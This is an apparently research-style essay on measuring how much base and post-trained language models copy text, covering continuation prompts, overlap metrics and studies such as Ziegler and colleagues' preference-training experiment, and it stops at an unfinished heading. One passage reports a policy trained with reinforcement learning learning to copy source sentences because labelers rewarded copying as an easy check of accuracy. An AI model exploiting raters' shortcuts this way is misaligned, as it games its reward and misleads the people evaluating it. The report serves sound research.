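# Getting base models to write summaries, reports and essays that can be compared with those of post-trained models

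## Why a base model and its post-trained version are hard to compare

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers train the network in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust it further to follow instructions, which produces the kind of assistant people know from chat products.

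A base model continues documents and has no training in answering requests. Asking it and its post-trained version to summarize the same article, then counting the words each borrows, is therefore not a simple way to test whether post-training makes a model copy more or less.

Post-training usually runs in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example requests paired with good answers, but only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains directly on these pairs, without a second network to score answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a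 scoring network grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These stages use far less text than pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) puts the SFT data at about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining.

### What a base model does with a request

Suppose the prompt is a newspaper article about a council's vote to close a swimming pool, followed by the line "Summarize this article." A post-trained model writes a summary, while a base model produces whatever tends to follow such a line in documents like those it was trained on. It might treat the line as part of a school worksheet and continue with "in no more than 80 words, then answer questions 1 to 5". It might also resume the article with a quote from the mayor, or produce a forum thread in which somebody complains about homework.

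*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes the same behaviour more generally. Given a bare instruction, base models repeat the question, make up extra ones, add context around it, or answer it poorly. QSTN's *Guide*, the manual of a software package for putting surveys to language models, gives a small example. Qwen3-0.6B-Base was given a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options, and continued with a remark about the percentage of people choosing each. When the prompt ended instead with the word "Answer" and an open bracket, the same model produced the letter A. The model is tiny, and a one-letter answer is very different from a thousand-word report. The new ending also may not account for the whole change, because only the second run was set to take the most likely token each time and to stop at the closing bracket.

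### A limit or a learned habit

Suppose the post-trained model does write its summary, but half of the sentences come word for word from the article. The model may be unable to rephrase the passage without losing or garbling facts. Or it may be able to rephrase, but post-training rewarded it for staying close to the source, perhaps because the example summaries were themselves stitched together from source sentences, or because raters preferred summaries with familiar wording and fewer mistakes. If the model can't rephrase accurately, the remedy is a more capable model. If it learned to copy during post-training, the remedy is to change the training data or the reward.

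The base model is the natural reference point because it is the same network before post-training. If it can write an equally good summary in its own words, inability is no longer a plausible explanation for the post-trained model's copying. If the base model copies just as much, post-training is less likely to be the cause, though separating the two explanations properly takes further tests.

Lin and colleagues give some reason to think the comparison is feasible. They took answers written by a post-trained model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model had chosen. Over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The disagreements were mostly about style (openers, transitions, disclaimers) and were larger early in the answer. But at every position the base model was given the chat model's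 answer up to that point, so the test shows how well a base model continues a good answer and gives little evidence about whether it would begin one. The models also date from 2023, and the result may not hold for models with heavier post-training.

A base model with a bad prompt can go wrong from the start, which can make the comparison misleading in either direction. If it writes a forum thread about homework instead of a summary, the output shares almost no phrases with the article. Its copy rate (the share of an output that repeats another text word for word) is then close to zero, and post-training seems to have created any copying in the post-trained model's summaries. If the base model instead prints the article a second time, its copy rate is close to 100%, and post-training seems to have removed the copying. The base model hasn't written a summary in either case, so these rates don't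 show how much it copies when it summarizes.

Chan and colleagues raise a related objection to studies of reasoning, arguing that a base model's output may not be a genuine attempt at the task. Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be reproducing that pattern, in which case the error isn't evidence about its ability to reason. Better pretraining data doesn't remove the problem, because good textbooks contain deliberate errors, and Chan and colleagues found some in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus.

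I think this applies only partly to copying, because counting shared words requires no standard of correctness and works on any text. The doubt about what kind of text the model has produced still applies, though. A copy rate for summaries is meaningful only if the outputs are summaries, and with a base model the researcher has to establish that first.

Getting a base model to write text that can be compared with a post-trained model's takes several choices, and each may change the copy rate on its own. The directions given below for these effects are inferences from how the models work.

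- **Framing.** A prompt that presents the text as a news brief or as a journal abstract also brings in that genre's customs about reusing wording.
- **Examples.** If the prompt shows finished summaries that lift sentences, the model will probably continue the pattern.
- **Chat markers.** Post-trained models expect fixed markers around each turn, and base models may never have met them. When Šekrst removed the markers from small post-trained models, their statements about themselves largely reverted to base-model behavior.
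- **Sampling.** Settings that favor the likeliest token may also favor repetition, because text that has already appeared is often the likeliest continuation.
- **Stopping.** A base model often runs on past the end of its summary, and whatever follows counts towards the total unless someone cuts it off.
- **Filtering.** Discarding failed outputs changes the sample, and it changes the base model's sample more, because the base model fails more often.

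### Copying from the prompt and copying from training

"Copying" can mean two things, which need to be measured separately. Source copying repeats text from the prompt, such as the article to be summarized. Training-data copying repeats text from the training data that is not in the prompt. Source copying is the main risk in summaries and reports written from supplied documents, and it is easy to check because the researcher has the source. An essay on a set topic usually has no source in the prompt, so any long copied passage must come from the training data. Checking for this requires searching a training corpus that may not be public.

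*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a case of base models copying from their training data. The study gave four base models a few solved test problems and one new problem, then let them generate up to the length limit with every stopping rule disabled. Some models answered the new problem and then wrote out other problems from the same test that were not in the prompt. A problem counted as reproduced only if the full question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched the original, ignoring only capitals and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in one of them, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

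Test problems are short and may well have occurred many times in the training data, so these rates can't be used to predict how often a base model will recite text in an essay. They do show that base models from different families differ in how much they recite, so post-training could appear to remove a lot of recitation in one family when another had almost none to remove. The recited problems also came after the answer, so an ordinary run with a stopping rule would have ended before them.

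### Which base models are available

A comparison needs both versions of the same model, and developers don't always publish both. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, although smaller Qwen 3 models have one. Models released in 2026 with public base versions include DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3-preview, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, ERNIE-5.5-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B.

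The best material comes from developers who also publish the checkpoints between the base model and the final one. For Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, the Allen Institute released the checkpoints and data of every stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists matched base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, for Olmo 3 at 7 billion and for Olmo 3.1 at 32 billion. In autumn 2026, all of them could be downloaded without an application. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release, from pretraining through reinforcement learning. Researchers can use such a series to see at which stage the copy rate changes. However, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which accompanies another family with public weights, data and training recipe, says that fully open models are increasingly rare and less capable than their open-weight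 peers.

### Chat text in the pretraining data

Even a published base model may have been trained on a good deal of instruction-following text, though little of it seems to come from ordinary web text. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several corpora and found none in the Pile, which predates widespread chatbots, and 0.28 per billion tokens in Dolma v1.7, a later corpus close to the one used to train OLMo 2. In the SFT data, the rate was between 2,400 and 2,900 per billion. One stock phrase is a crude marker for assistant-style writing, but a gap of four orders of magnitude is large enough to tolerate a lot of error.

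Developers add the larger amounts of instruction and reasoning data to base training on purpose. Olmo 3's base training consists of pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens, and a last stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues report that the midtraining data includes 6.1 billion tokens of instruction data, part of it sampled from an SFT set, and about 8.3 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning written by other models. They added both to prepare the model for post-training, and found that the base model's benchmark average also rose, from 48.8 to 50.7.

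The long-document stage matters even more for research on summaries. In that stage, the developers had OLMo 2 Instruct, a post-trained model, write short exercises about passages of scientific papers, then inserted the exercises into the papers. One of the twelve exercise formats was a short summary, so the Olmo 3 base model has trained on a post-trained model's summaries, placed in the same papers. If those summaries copied heavily from the passages, the base model could have learned to copy before its official post-training began, and a comparison of the two versions would then understate the effect of instruction data.

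Olmo 3's data can at least be inspected. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases, 27 of which offered open weights but only limited access to data and code. None of those 27 met the audit's criterion for disclosing which kinds of text the data contained. Insufficient documentation is not evidence that a model was trained on instruction data, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise could not rule out that the Llama and Mistral base models were trained on other models' output.

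The label "base" doesn't always show whether a model has had post-training. In the model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen describes the weights as "pre-trained only" and says that the markers used in chats were trained, but lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". A user who needed a clean starting point asked on Qwen's discussion page for the model which description was correct.

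Arcee AI published one checkpoint, TrueBase, with this problem in mind. Its 2026 release post, *Trinity Large*, states that most "base" releases include some instruction data, and offers three versions of one 400-billion-parameter model: Preview, with light post-training; Base, after the full 17 trillion tokens of pretraining; and TrueBase, saved at 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data. TrueBase is probably the cleanest large base model available, but its training data may still include synthetic text. Arcee AI reports more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the whole run, and the stages after TrueBase used only 7 trillion tokens in total, so if all the synthetic text was used, at least a trillion tokens of it went into TrueBase. TrueBase is also harder to compare with Preview, which had 7 trillion more tokens of pretraining as well as post-training, so a difference in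 copying between the two could come from either. Base is a closer match for Preview, but is more likely than TrueBase to have been trained on instructions.

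## Measuring how much of a text is copied

A researcher has to decide what counts as copying before comparing two models' copy rates. If one summary takes a twelve-word sentence from the article and another takes twelve scattered nouns, both borrow twelve words, but most readers would call only the first one copying. Common measures differ in how they score such cases, so the choice of measure can change which of two models appears to copy more.

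### Copying from a supplied source

The simplest measure is the share of output sentences that appear whole in the source. In *Get To The Point* (2017), a paper on an early neural summarizer, the system copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, against 1.3% for the reference summaries. This measure is easy to understand, but it misses any copied sentence in which even one word has changed. The 35% therefore excludes sentences the system made by shortening article sentences or joining pieces of them.

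A finer measure looks at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *A more abstractive summarization model* (2020) gives the usual formula for the share of novel n-grams:

novelty(n) = (distinct n-grams in the output that are not in the source) / (distinct n-grams in the output)

For a summarizer of the same type, 0.07% of single words and 13.5% of word pairs did not appear in the article. In the reference summaries, the figures were 2.23% and 49.97%. Because even the reference summaries took almost all their single words from the article, longer runs of words are a better measure of copying.

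The formula has two weaknesses that matter for base models. It counts each distinct n-gram once, so a model that gets stuck and prints a copied sentence ten times scores the same as one that prints it once. It also counts mistakes as novelty. In *Get To The Point*, a simpler baseline system produced more novel n-grams than the final one, but these included wrongly copied words and fabrications.

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, introduced the two measures that summarization researchers now often use, coverage and density. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest run starting there that also occurs in the article. If it finds one, it records the run as a fragment and jumps to the word after it. Otherwise, it marks the word as new and moves on by one. With S the output, |S| its length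 in words and f each fragment it shares with the source:

coverage = (1/|S|) Σ|f|

density = (1/|S|) Σ|f|²

Coverage is the share of the output's words that lie in fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with words outside any fragment counting as zero. The formula for density squares each fragment's length because, for example, each of the 12 words in a 12-word fragment scores 12.

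An invented 50-word summary shares fragments of 12, 6 and 5 words with its article, plus seven single words. The fragments add up to 30 words, so coverage is 30/50 = 0.60. The squares of their lengths add up to 144 + 36 + 25 + 7 = 212, so density is 212/50 = 4.24. If the same 30 words were all scattered, density would fall to 0.60, and if they formed one unbroken passage, it would rise to 900/50 = 18. Coverage would be 0.60 in both cases.

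Single shared words, including "the" and "of", count as fragments, so coverage is high even for text that most people would call a paraphrase. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared summaries of about 50 words by freelance writers and by Instruct Davinci, an early post-trained model from OpenAI. Coverage was 0.81 for the writers and 0.92 for the model, and density was 2.07 and 12.1. The model is long out of date, but the comparison shows why coverage alone isn't enough, since density can differ greatly when coverage differs only a little. The writers' density also gives a rough idea of what to expect when competent people summarize news without being told to avoid copying.

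A fully copied text has a density equal to its length, so density is only comparable between outputs of similar length.

### Copying from the training data

Researchers measure how much a model copies from its training data by searching for its output's n-grams in a corpus, ideally the one the model trained on. The basic measure is n-gram overlap, the share of the output's n-grams that occur anywhere in the corpus. Many papers instead report the share that does not occur, called n-gram novelty or originality.

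Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, count words instead of n-grams. They call a word unique at length L if no run of L or more words containing it occurs in the corpus. The L-uniqueness of a text x, uniq(x, L), is the share of its words that are unique at length L. *What to Forget in Unlearning* (2026) instead measures the share of words that lie in a matching run of at least N words. With exact matching and the same minimum length, the two shares add up to 1.

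The Creativity Index of Lu and colleagues adds up L-uniqueness over a range of lengths:

Creativity Index = uniq(x, 5) + uniq(x, 6) + … + uniq(x, 12)

The index runs from 0, when matches of 12 words or more cover the whole text, to 8, when the text has no match of 5 words or more. Lu and colleagues chose match lengths of 5 to 12 words because, for most texts, uniqueness was close to 0 at lengths up to 5 and close to 1 from 12 upwards. Their search can also accept near-verbatim matches, so studies that use the index should state whether they counted these.

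*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) defines an output's overlap rate as the share of its characters that lie in strings of at least 50 characters (about nine English words) found verbatim online.

### Why the length of the match decides the result

Suppose that the fragments of 12, 6 and 5 words in the invented summary also occur in a training corpus, and that no other run of five or more words does. The same 50 words then give these results:

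| Minimum length | n-gram overlap | Words in matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 of 46 (24%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| 6 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| 8 | 5 of 43 (12%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| 12 | 1 of 39 (3%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| 13 | 0 of 38 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The text's Creativity Index is 0.54 + 0.64 + (6 × 0.76) = 5.74. Depending on the measure and the minimum length, the text is 46% copied, 3% copied or entirely original.

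The choice of n can change which of two texts looks more original. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared human writing with text from Pythia-12B, a base model trained on the Pile. The model's text looked more original on runs of two tokens (8% were new, against 5% for the human text) but less original on runs of ten (93% against 98%). The order changed at around n = 4. A plausible reading is that the model combines words a little more oddly than people do and copies longer passages more often.

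The reversal can also go the other way. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked models for single lines of poetry. In the human lines, 18.8% of the 4-grams were new, against 13.5% for the small base model OLMo-1B. For 6-grams, the figures were 46.2% for the human lines and 52.7% for the model's. A line of verse has only a few 6-grams, so these figures are probably less stable than those for longer texts.

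Padmakumar and colleagues used n = 4, 5 and 6 because almost all shorter n-grams already appear in the corpus and almost all longer ones are new. This is a sensible way to find a range in which texts differ, but it doesn't settle which n in that range corresponds to copying in the ordinary sense, so it's safer to report the whole curve. Merrill and colleagues also offer a summary that doesn't require choosing n. For each position in a text, they find the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that occurs in the corpus, then report the average and maximum. These were 4.74 and 66 tokens for the human text, and 6.19 and 376 for Pythia-12B.

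The units also need checking, because Merrill and colleagues count tokens while Lu and colleagues count words. An n of 5 therefore usually covers less text in Merrill and colleagues' study.

### The corpus, its date and common phrases

A text looks less original when it is compared with a larger corpus, because a larger corpus contains more phrases. Padmakumar and colleagues scored the same reference solutions to puzzles about the creative use of household objects against two corpora. The Pile lacked 74.8% of the solutions' 5-grams, while Dolma, which is several times larger, lacked only 60.1%.

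The corpus also has to cover the model's training data, or copied passages can pass as original. Lu and colleagues used RedPajama, a large collection of web pages, but not to compare GPT-4 with human writers, because RedPajama ends two years before GPT-4's knowledge cutoff and GPT-4 was also trained on private data. For that comparison, they searched text generated by other models and summed uniqueness only over passages of 5 to 7 words. Those index values have a maximum of 3, so they cannot be compared directly with values that have a maximum of 8.

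A corpus used to compare a base model with its post-trained version should include both pretraining and post-training data. If it holds only pretraining data, phrases that the post-trained model copied from its example answers will count as new, and post-training will seem to have made the model more original. Padmakumar and colleagues included both kinds of data, while Lu and colleagues searched web text. This difference may help explain why the two studies disagree about the effect of post-training.

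A published text used as a human baseline may itself be in the corpus. Merrill and colleagues first tried documents held out of the Pile's training data, but found that 25% of them shared a run of 50 tokens with that data, so they switched to text written after the Pile was collected. Lu and colleagues kept some older texts, such as famous speeches, but removed from the corpus any document that copied, quoted or cited the text being tested.

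Even with a perfect corpus, a match doesn't prove that the model memorized anything. *What to Forget in Unlearning* counts only runs of at least five words because shorter ones often match by coincidence, but longer ones can too. Aerni and colleagues give two matches of about 50 characters, which add equally to the overlap rate. One is "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anybody might write. The other, "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", breaks off mid-word and appears on only a handful of web pages.

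How often a passage occurs in the training data helps tell such cases apart. One 64-token string that Pythia-12B produced was the start of a standard software license, which occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. A researcher can list how often each long match occurs and report separately those that occur only a few times.

### What word matching misses

Recent criticism of n-gram novelty mostly concerns its use as a measure of creativity. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge expressions in passages of fiction by people and by models. The researchers scored each expression's novelty by how improbable it was given the n-gram counts in a training corpus. About 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter did not strike the writers as creative.

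That figure is weaker evidence against the measure than it sounds. The writers marked only about 7% of all the expressions as novel, so a low share was likely in any group, and the odds that an expression was creative did rise with n-gram novelty. More importantly for copying, the more novel expressions in text from OLMo 2 and its predecessor OLMo were less likely to make sense in context, while human writing showed no such pattern. A low copy rate can therefore be a sign of poor writing. Padmakumar and colleagues address this problem by taking the harmonic mean of originality and a quality score, which is low whenever either is low. Reporting the two separately seems better for a study of copying, since the combined score can rise when the writing improves but the copying stays the same.

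N-gram measures also miss paraphrase, because a model that rewrites a training document sentence by sentence may share no long run of words with it. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead search the pretraining corpus for passages with a similar meaning. They divide each similarity score by the median score of comparable human-written text, so 1 means as close to the corpus as human writing usually is. This catches rewording, but it also gives a high score when two writers independently explain the same fact. Scores were higher for school mathematics problems than for other tasks, because there are few ways to write out a correct solution. Similarity of meaning is a useful second measure, but it can't replace a count of repeated words for testing whether a model copies word for word.

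### What to subtract or report separately

Researchers often end a base model's prompt with the opening words of a human-written answer, so some of the copied text may come from the researcher. If the researcher supplied the 12-word fragment in the invented summary this way, the model wrote only 38 words, 18 of them copied. Measured on those 38 words alone, coverage falls from 0.60 to 0.47 and density from 4.24 to 1.79.

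Text copied from the prompt can also make an output look more original than it is in a corpus search. Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT continue passages from novels, and the Creativity Index rose slightly when the prompt contained more of the human text. They suggest that the model was copying from the prompt. The novels were published after the corpus ended, so copied sentences would have looked original. The rise could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the possibility of such copying is a good reason to check every output against its prompt before searching the corpus.

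For each string found online, Aerni and colleagues subtract the length of the longest piece it shares with the prompt. If that piece is 30 characters long, a 70-character match is reduced to 40 and doesn't count, while a 120-character match is reduced to 90 and still counts, because the model has reproduced a good deal of text around the shared piece.

If the prompt includes finished examples, the rate of copying from them should be measured and reported separately from the rate of copying from the article. Otherwise, if a model summarizes an article about a swimming pool and borrows a phrase from an example about a bus strike, a comparison with the article alone will count the phrase as new.

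Quotations, titles and names are harder to treat because a writer is supposed to reproduce them exactly. "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" is five words long, so it reaches the usual threshold. A summary that quotes someone accurately will have a higher density than one that omits the quotation. Deleting all quotations would go too far, since Aerni and colleagues found that models sometimes reproduce a quotation with the wrong attribution or none. Reporting the copy rate with and without quotations, titles and names shows how much of it comes from them.

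### Copying on ordinary writing tasks

Aerni and colleagues measured how much models copy when users aren't trying to make them copy. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 everyday tasks, including short stories, satire, tutorials, news articles, encyclopedia entries, book reviews and recommendation letters. They gave these to post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and searched for the outputs in 10 terabytes of web text from before March 2022. Some of the models had trained on later or private text, so the true rates are probably higher than the measured ones.

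On average, between 7% and 15% of a model's text lay in matching strings of 50 characters or more. Only about 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. An average copy rate therefore mostly reflects short matches, many of them stock phrases, and can hide a few outputs that recite whole paragraphs.

For comparison, the study used 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations from the discussion site Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended. The median human text in each group had no match, while the models' medians reached 7.5%. The average for the human film reviews was above 7%, though, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites. Anyone using human texts as a baseline needs to check them for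 plagiarism first.

The amount of overlap depended on the type of task, the topic and the instructions. Expository writing, which explains or informs, had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia entries averaged over 27%. News articles about events from before the models' knowledge cutoff had almost twice the overlap of articles about later events. Instructing the models to avoid existing text in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) cut the Llama 3.1 models' average overlap from around 16% to around 6%.

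The study included no base models, so it can't show how much they copy or whether the task affects them as strongly. But task differences of this size could easily produce a false difference between a base model and its post-trained version. Suppose both models copy 27% of the text when they write an encyclopedia entry and 5% when they write a personal essay, and a researcher asks each for 100 texts about black holes. If the base model writes 80 entries and 20 essays, its average is 22.6%. If the post-trained model writes 20 entries and 80 essays, its average is 9.4%. Post-training would seem to have more than halved copying, although the two models copy equally in each genre. To avoid this, the researcher has to give both models the same topics, get the same kind of text from both, and compare the copy rates within each genre.

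## Writing the task as a document to be continued

A researcher can get a base model to write a particular kind of text by giving it the beginning of a document in which that text would naturally come next. This is called continuation framing.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. A base model learns how people's writing tends to continue, so they look for prompts that a person would continue by doing the task. But the model's probabilities cover every way anyone might continue the text, so a good prompt has to fit the wanted continuation and be "inconsistent" with unwanted ones. For example, the line "Summarize this article." could be followed by a summary or just as easily by the rest of a school worksheet.

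"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" tested French-to-English translation on two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. With the larger one, a prompt from the original GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A plainer layout, with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it, scored 33.3, higher than the original format with ten example translations added (27.9). This was a single task, and the scores measure translation quality, not copying. Still, a base model that seems incapable of a task may only have been given a bad prompt.

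### Building the prompt

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a type of document in which the wanted text comes after its source. A base model can use only the words before the one it is predicting. A news page with its summary at the top has the wrong order, while a forum post with a short version at the end has the right one.
2. Put in the source, with the layout it would have in that document.
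3. Add a cue, which is a label, heading or phrase that people write just before text of the wanted kind.
4. End the prompt where the answer begins. Even a space after the cue can do harm, because many tokenizers join a space to the word that follows it.

The cue can also mark where the answer should end. In one of QSTN's examples, the prompt ends with "Participant response:" and a pair of opening angle brackets, and the software stops generation when the model prints the closing pair. According to the guide, such endings make the right kind of answer more likely but don't guarantee it.

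### Prompts for a summary, a report and an essay

The following prompts use an invented news story. No one seems to have published a count of how often prompts like these fail, so the failures described here are mostly inferred from how base models work.

A summary prompt can be very short apart from the article:

```
City council votes to close Hallam Road pool

The city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Hallam Road swimming pool in March. Repairing the roof would cost $2.1 million, according to a survey from last year. About 900 people a week use the pool. Swimming clubs will get reduced rates at the Denby leisure center, six miles away.

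TL;DR:
```

The prompt is meant to elicit a sentence or two about the closure. If it includes the headline, which is already a one-line summary, the model may repeat it, producing a passable summary with a copy rate of 100%. Leaving the headline out of both models' prompts avoids this. Forum users often follow "TL;DR:" with a joke or a complaint, so the model may also write a remark about the council that shares almost no words with the article.

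A report needs more scaffolding:

```
THE CLOSURE OF HALLAM ROAD POOL
Effects on swimming in the city

Report to the Parks and Leisure Committee
Policy Office, January 14, 2025

SOURCE NOTES

Note A. Roof survey, June 2024. The surveyor found
corrosion in nine of the fourteen roof beams and put the
cost of repairs at $2.1 million.

Note B. Attendance records, 2023-24. About 900 people used
the pool each week. A third came with a school or a club.

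Note C. Letter from the Denby leisure center, November
2024. The center can offer clubs six hours a week at
reduced rates.

REPORT

1. Who will lose access to swimming
```

Reports usually list their sources at the end, but a base model can't use text that comes after the part it is writing, so this prompt puts the sources first. That order is less typical and makes the next part of the document harder to predict. The model may restate the notes one after another in nearly the same words, or go straight from the first heading to a list of further headings. If the prompt stopped before "REPORT", the model would probably invent a Note D. A batch of half invented and half restated notes would have a middling copy rate despite containing no reports, because invented notes share little with the sources and restated notes share nearly everything.

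Adding a line such as "The authors describe these findings in their own words" would probably reduce copying, so it should be in both models' prompts or in neither.

For an essay there is no source to supply, and the prompt relies on a title, a byline and some opening words:

```
What a Town Loses When Its Pool Closes

By Ruth Ellery

Most people who learned to swim in a public pool can still
```

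The opening words here are invented. A study would use the first words of a human-written essay, cut off mid-sentence so that the model has to begin by finishing the sentence. Given only a title and byline, it might instead print a publication date, an author biography or a request to subscribe. Even with the opening words, it may write three paragraphs and then a row of reader comments.

Lin and colleagues' base and chat models disagreed most near the start of an answer, so a researcher who supplies the opening words replaces some of the text where the two models would have differed most. A longer opening gives more control over the genre but leaves less to compare.

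### Where the "TL;DR:" cue comes from

Internet users write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short version of a long post. Its use as a prompt goes back to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's base model GPT-2. The researchers added "TL;DR" to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, let the model write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences it wrote as the summary.

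The summaries were scored with ROUGE, which counts words and word sequences shared with a human-written summary. The average score was 21.4 with the cue and 15.0 without it. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and its first three sentences scored 31.6. The cue clearly changed what the model wrote, but the summaries were hardly better than random sentences. They often focused on recent content from the article or confused details such as how many cars had crashed.

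Radford and colleagues also say that top-k sampling with k = 2 reduced repetition and gave more abstractive summaries (ones less dependent on the source's wording) than greedy decoding. This method picks between the two most likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities, whereas greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is an informal observation from reading the outputs.

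The direction is plausible, though, because a small chance of deviating at each step can break up many long copied runs. Suppose the model has begun to copy a 20-token sentence, and at each step the next source token has 95% of the two leading tokens' combined probability. Greedy decoding copies the whole sentence every time, while sampling with k = 2 copies all 20 tokens only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This is only an illustration, since real probabilities vary from token to token, and a model that leaves the source's wording can return to it a few words later.

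### An early matched comparison

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is an early comparison of a base model and its post-trained versions on the same summarization task. In that study, GPT-2 copied from the source some of the time, and reinforcement learning made it copy far more. The GPT-2 report, however, describes the model's output on some tasks as "fully abstractive", apparently in contrast to systems that select passages from the source.

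"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Each news article or Reddit post was cut to 500 tokens and followed by the cue "TL;DR:", and the model then wrote up to 75 tokens. Paid labelers saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. A second network learned to predict their choices from about 60,000 of these comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to write summaries that this network scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

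The researchers also trained a supervised model on human-written summaries and applied the same reinforcement learning to a copy of it. All the models got the same cue and temperature, which was 0.5 for the news articles and 0.7 for the Reddit posts. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for news and the second is for Reddit. A dash means the paper gives no number.

| Summaries from | Whole sentences copied | Source's first three words copied | Accurate, out of 30 |
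|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.4% / 1.3% | 6 / 6 |
| Supervised model | – | 9.4% / 1.5% | 19 / 8 |
| Base model + reinforcement learning | 98% / 71% | 77.6% / 28.3% | 29 / 26 |
| Supervised model + reinforcement learning | 30% / 6% | 16.6% / 7.9% | 20 / 11 |
| Human writers | – | 5.1% / 0.6% | – |

The base model's rate of whole-sentence copying appears only in a chart, but Ziegler and colleagues describe its summaries as the most novel. They report exact figures for every model on the first-three-words measure, which only detects copying from the beginning of the source. On Reddit posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey", the model trained by reinforcement learning copied the first three words in only 0.2% of cases. It skipped the greeting and copied from further down.

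One of the articles was about a solar-powered plane stuck in China. The base model summarized it briefly and in its own words, but understated the stay by half a week: "The plane has been grounded in China for two weeks because of bad weather." The model trained by reinforcement learning took its sentences from the article and gave the stay as two and a half weeks.

Most of the base model's summaries were worse than that. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 articles from each dataset, so the figures are rough, but a gap between 6 and 29 is far too large to be chance. The base model got something wrong in four out of five summaries, so its low copy rate can't show that it could summarize in its own words.

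One explanation Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it was the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but none to penalize copying. When the base model happened to copy, its summary was accurate, so training reinforced copying.

That reading doesn't explain why labelers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. They also preferred the source's first three sentences to the human summaries, by similar margins. The other reading is that labelers who wanted to work quickly used copying as a test of accuracy, since they could easily check whether a sentence appeared in the article. The researchers collected labels while training ran, which made quality control harder, and they failed to catch this.

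Both explanations fit the results, and under both, the copying came from what the labelers rewarded. The starting point also mattered, since similar reinforcement learning produced much less copying when it began from the supervised model. However, only 20 of 30 news summaries and 11 of 30 Reddit summaries were then accurate. For a model of this size, paraphrasing seems to have made the summaries considerably less accurate.

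Using the same cue for every model was sensible, but it could still favor the model trained by reinforcement learning, which had seen the cue in about two million training episodes. The base model had only whatever it had picked up from the web.

*Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models* (2023) compared Llama-7B and Falcon-7B with instruction-tuned versions of each. The tuned versions' summaries contained fewer new words and word pairs, which the paper attributes to fewer hallucinations. If that is right, some of the new wording in the base models' summaries was wrong. Single words and word pairs are also too short to measure copying well.

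### How the cue itself can change the copy rate

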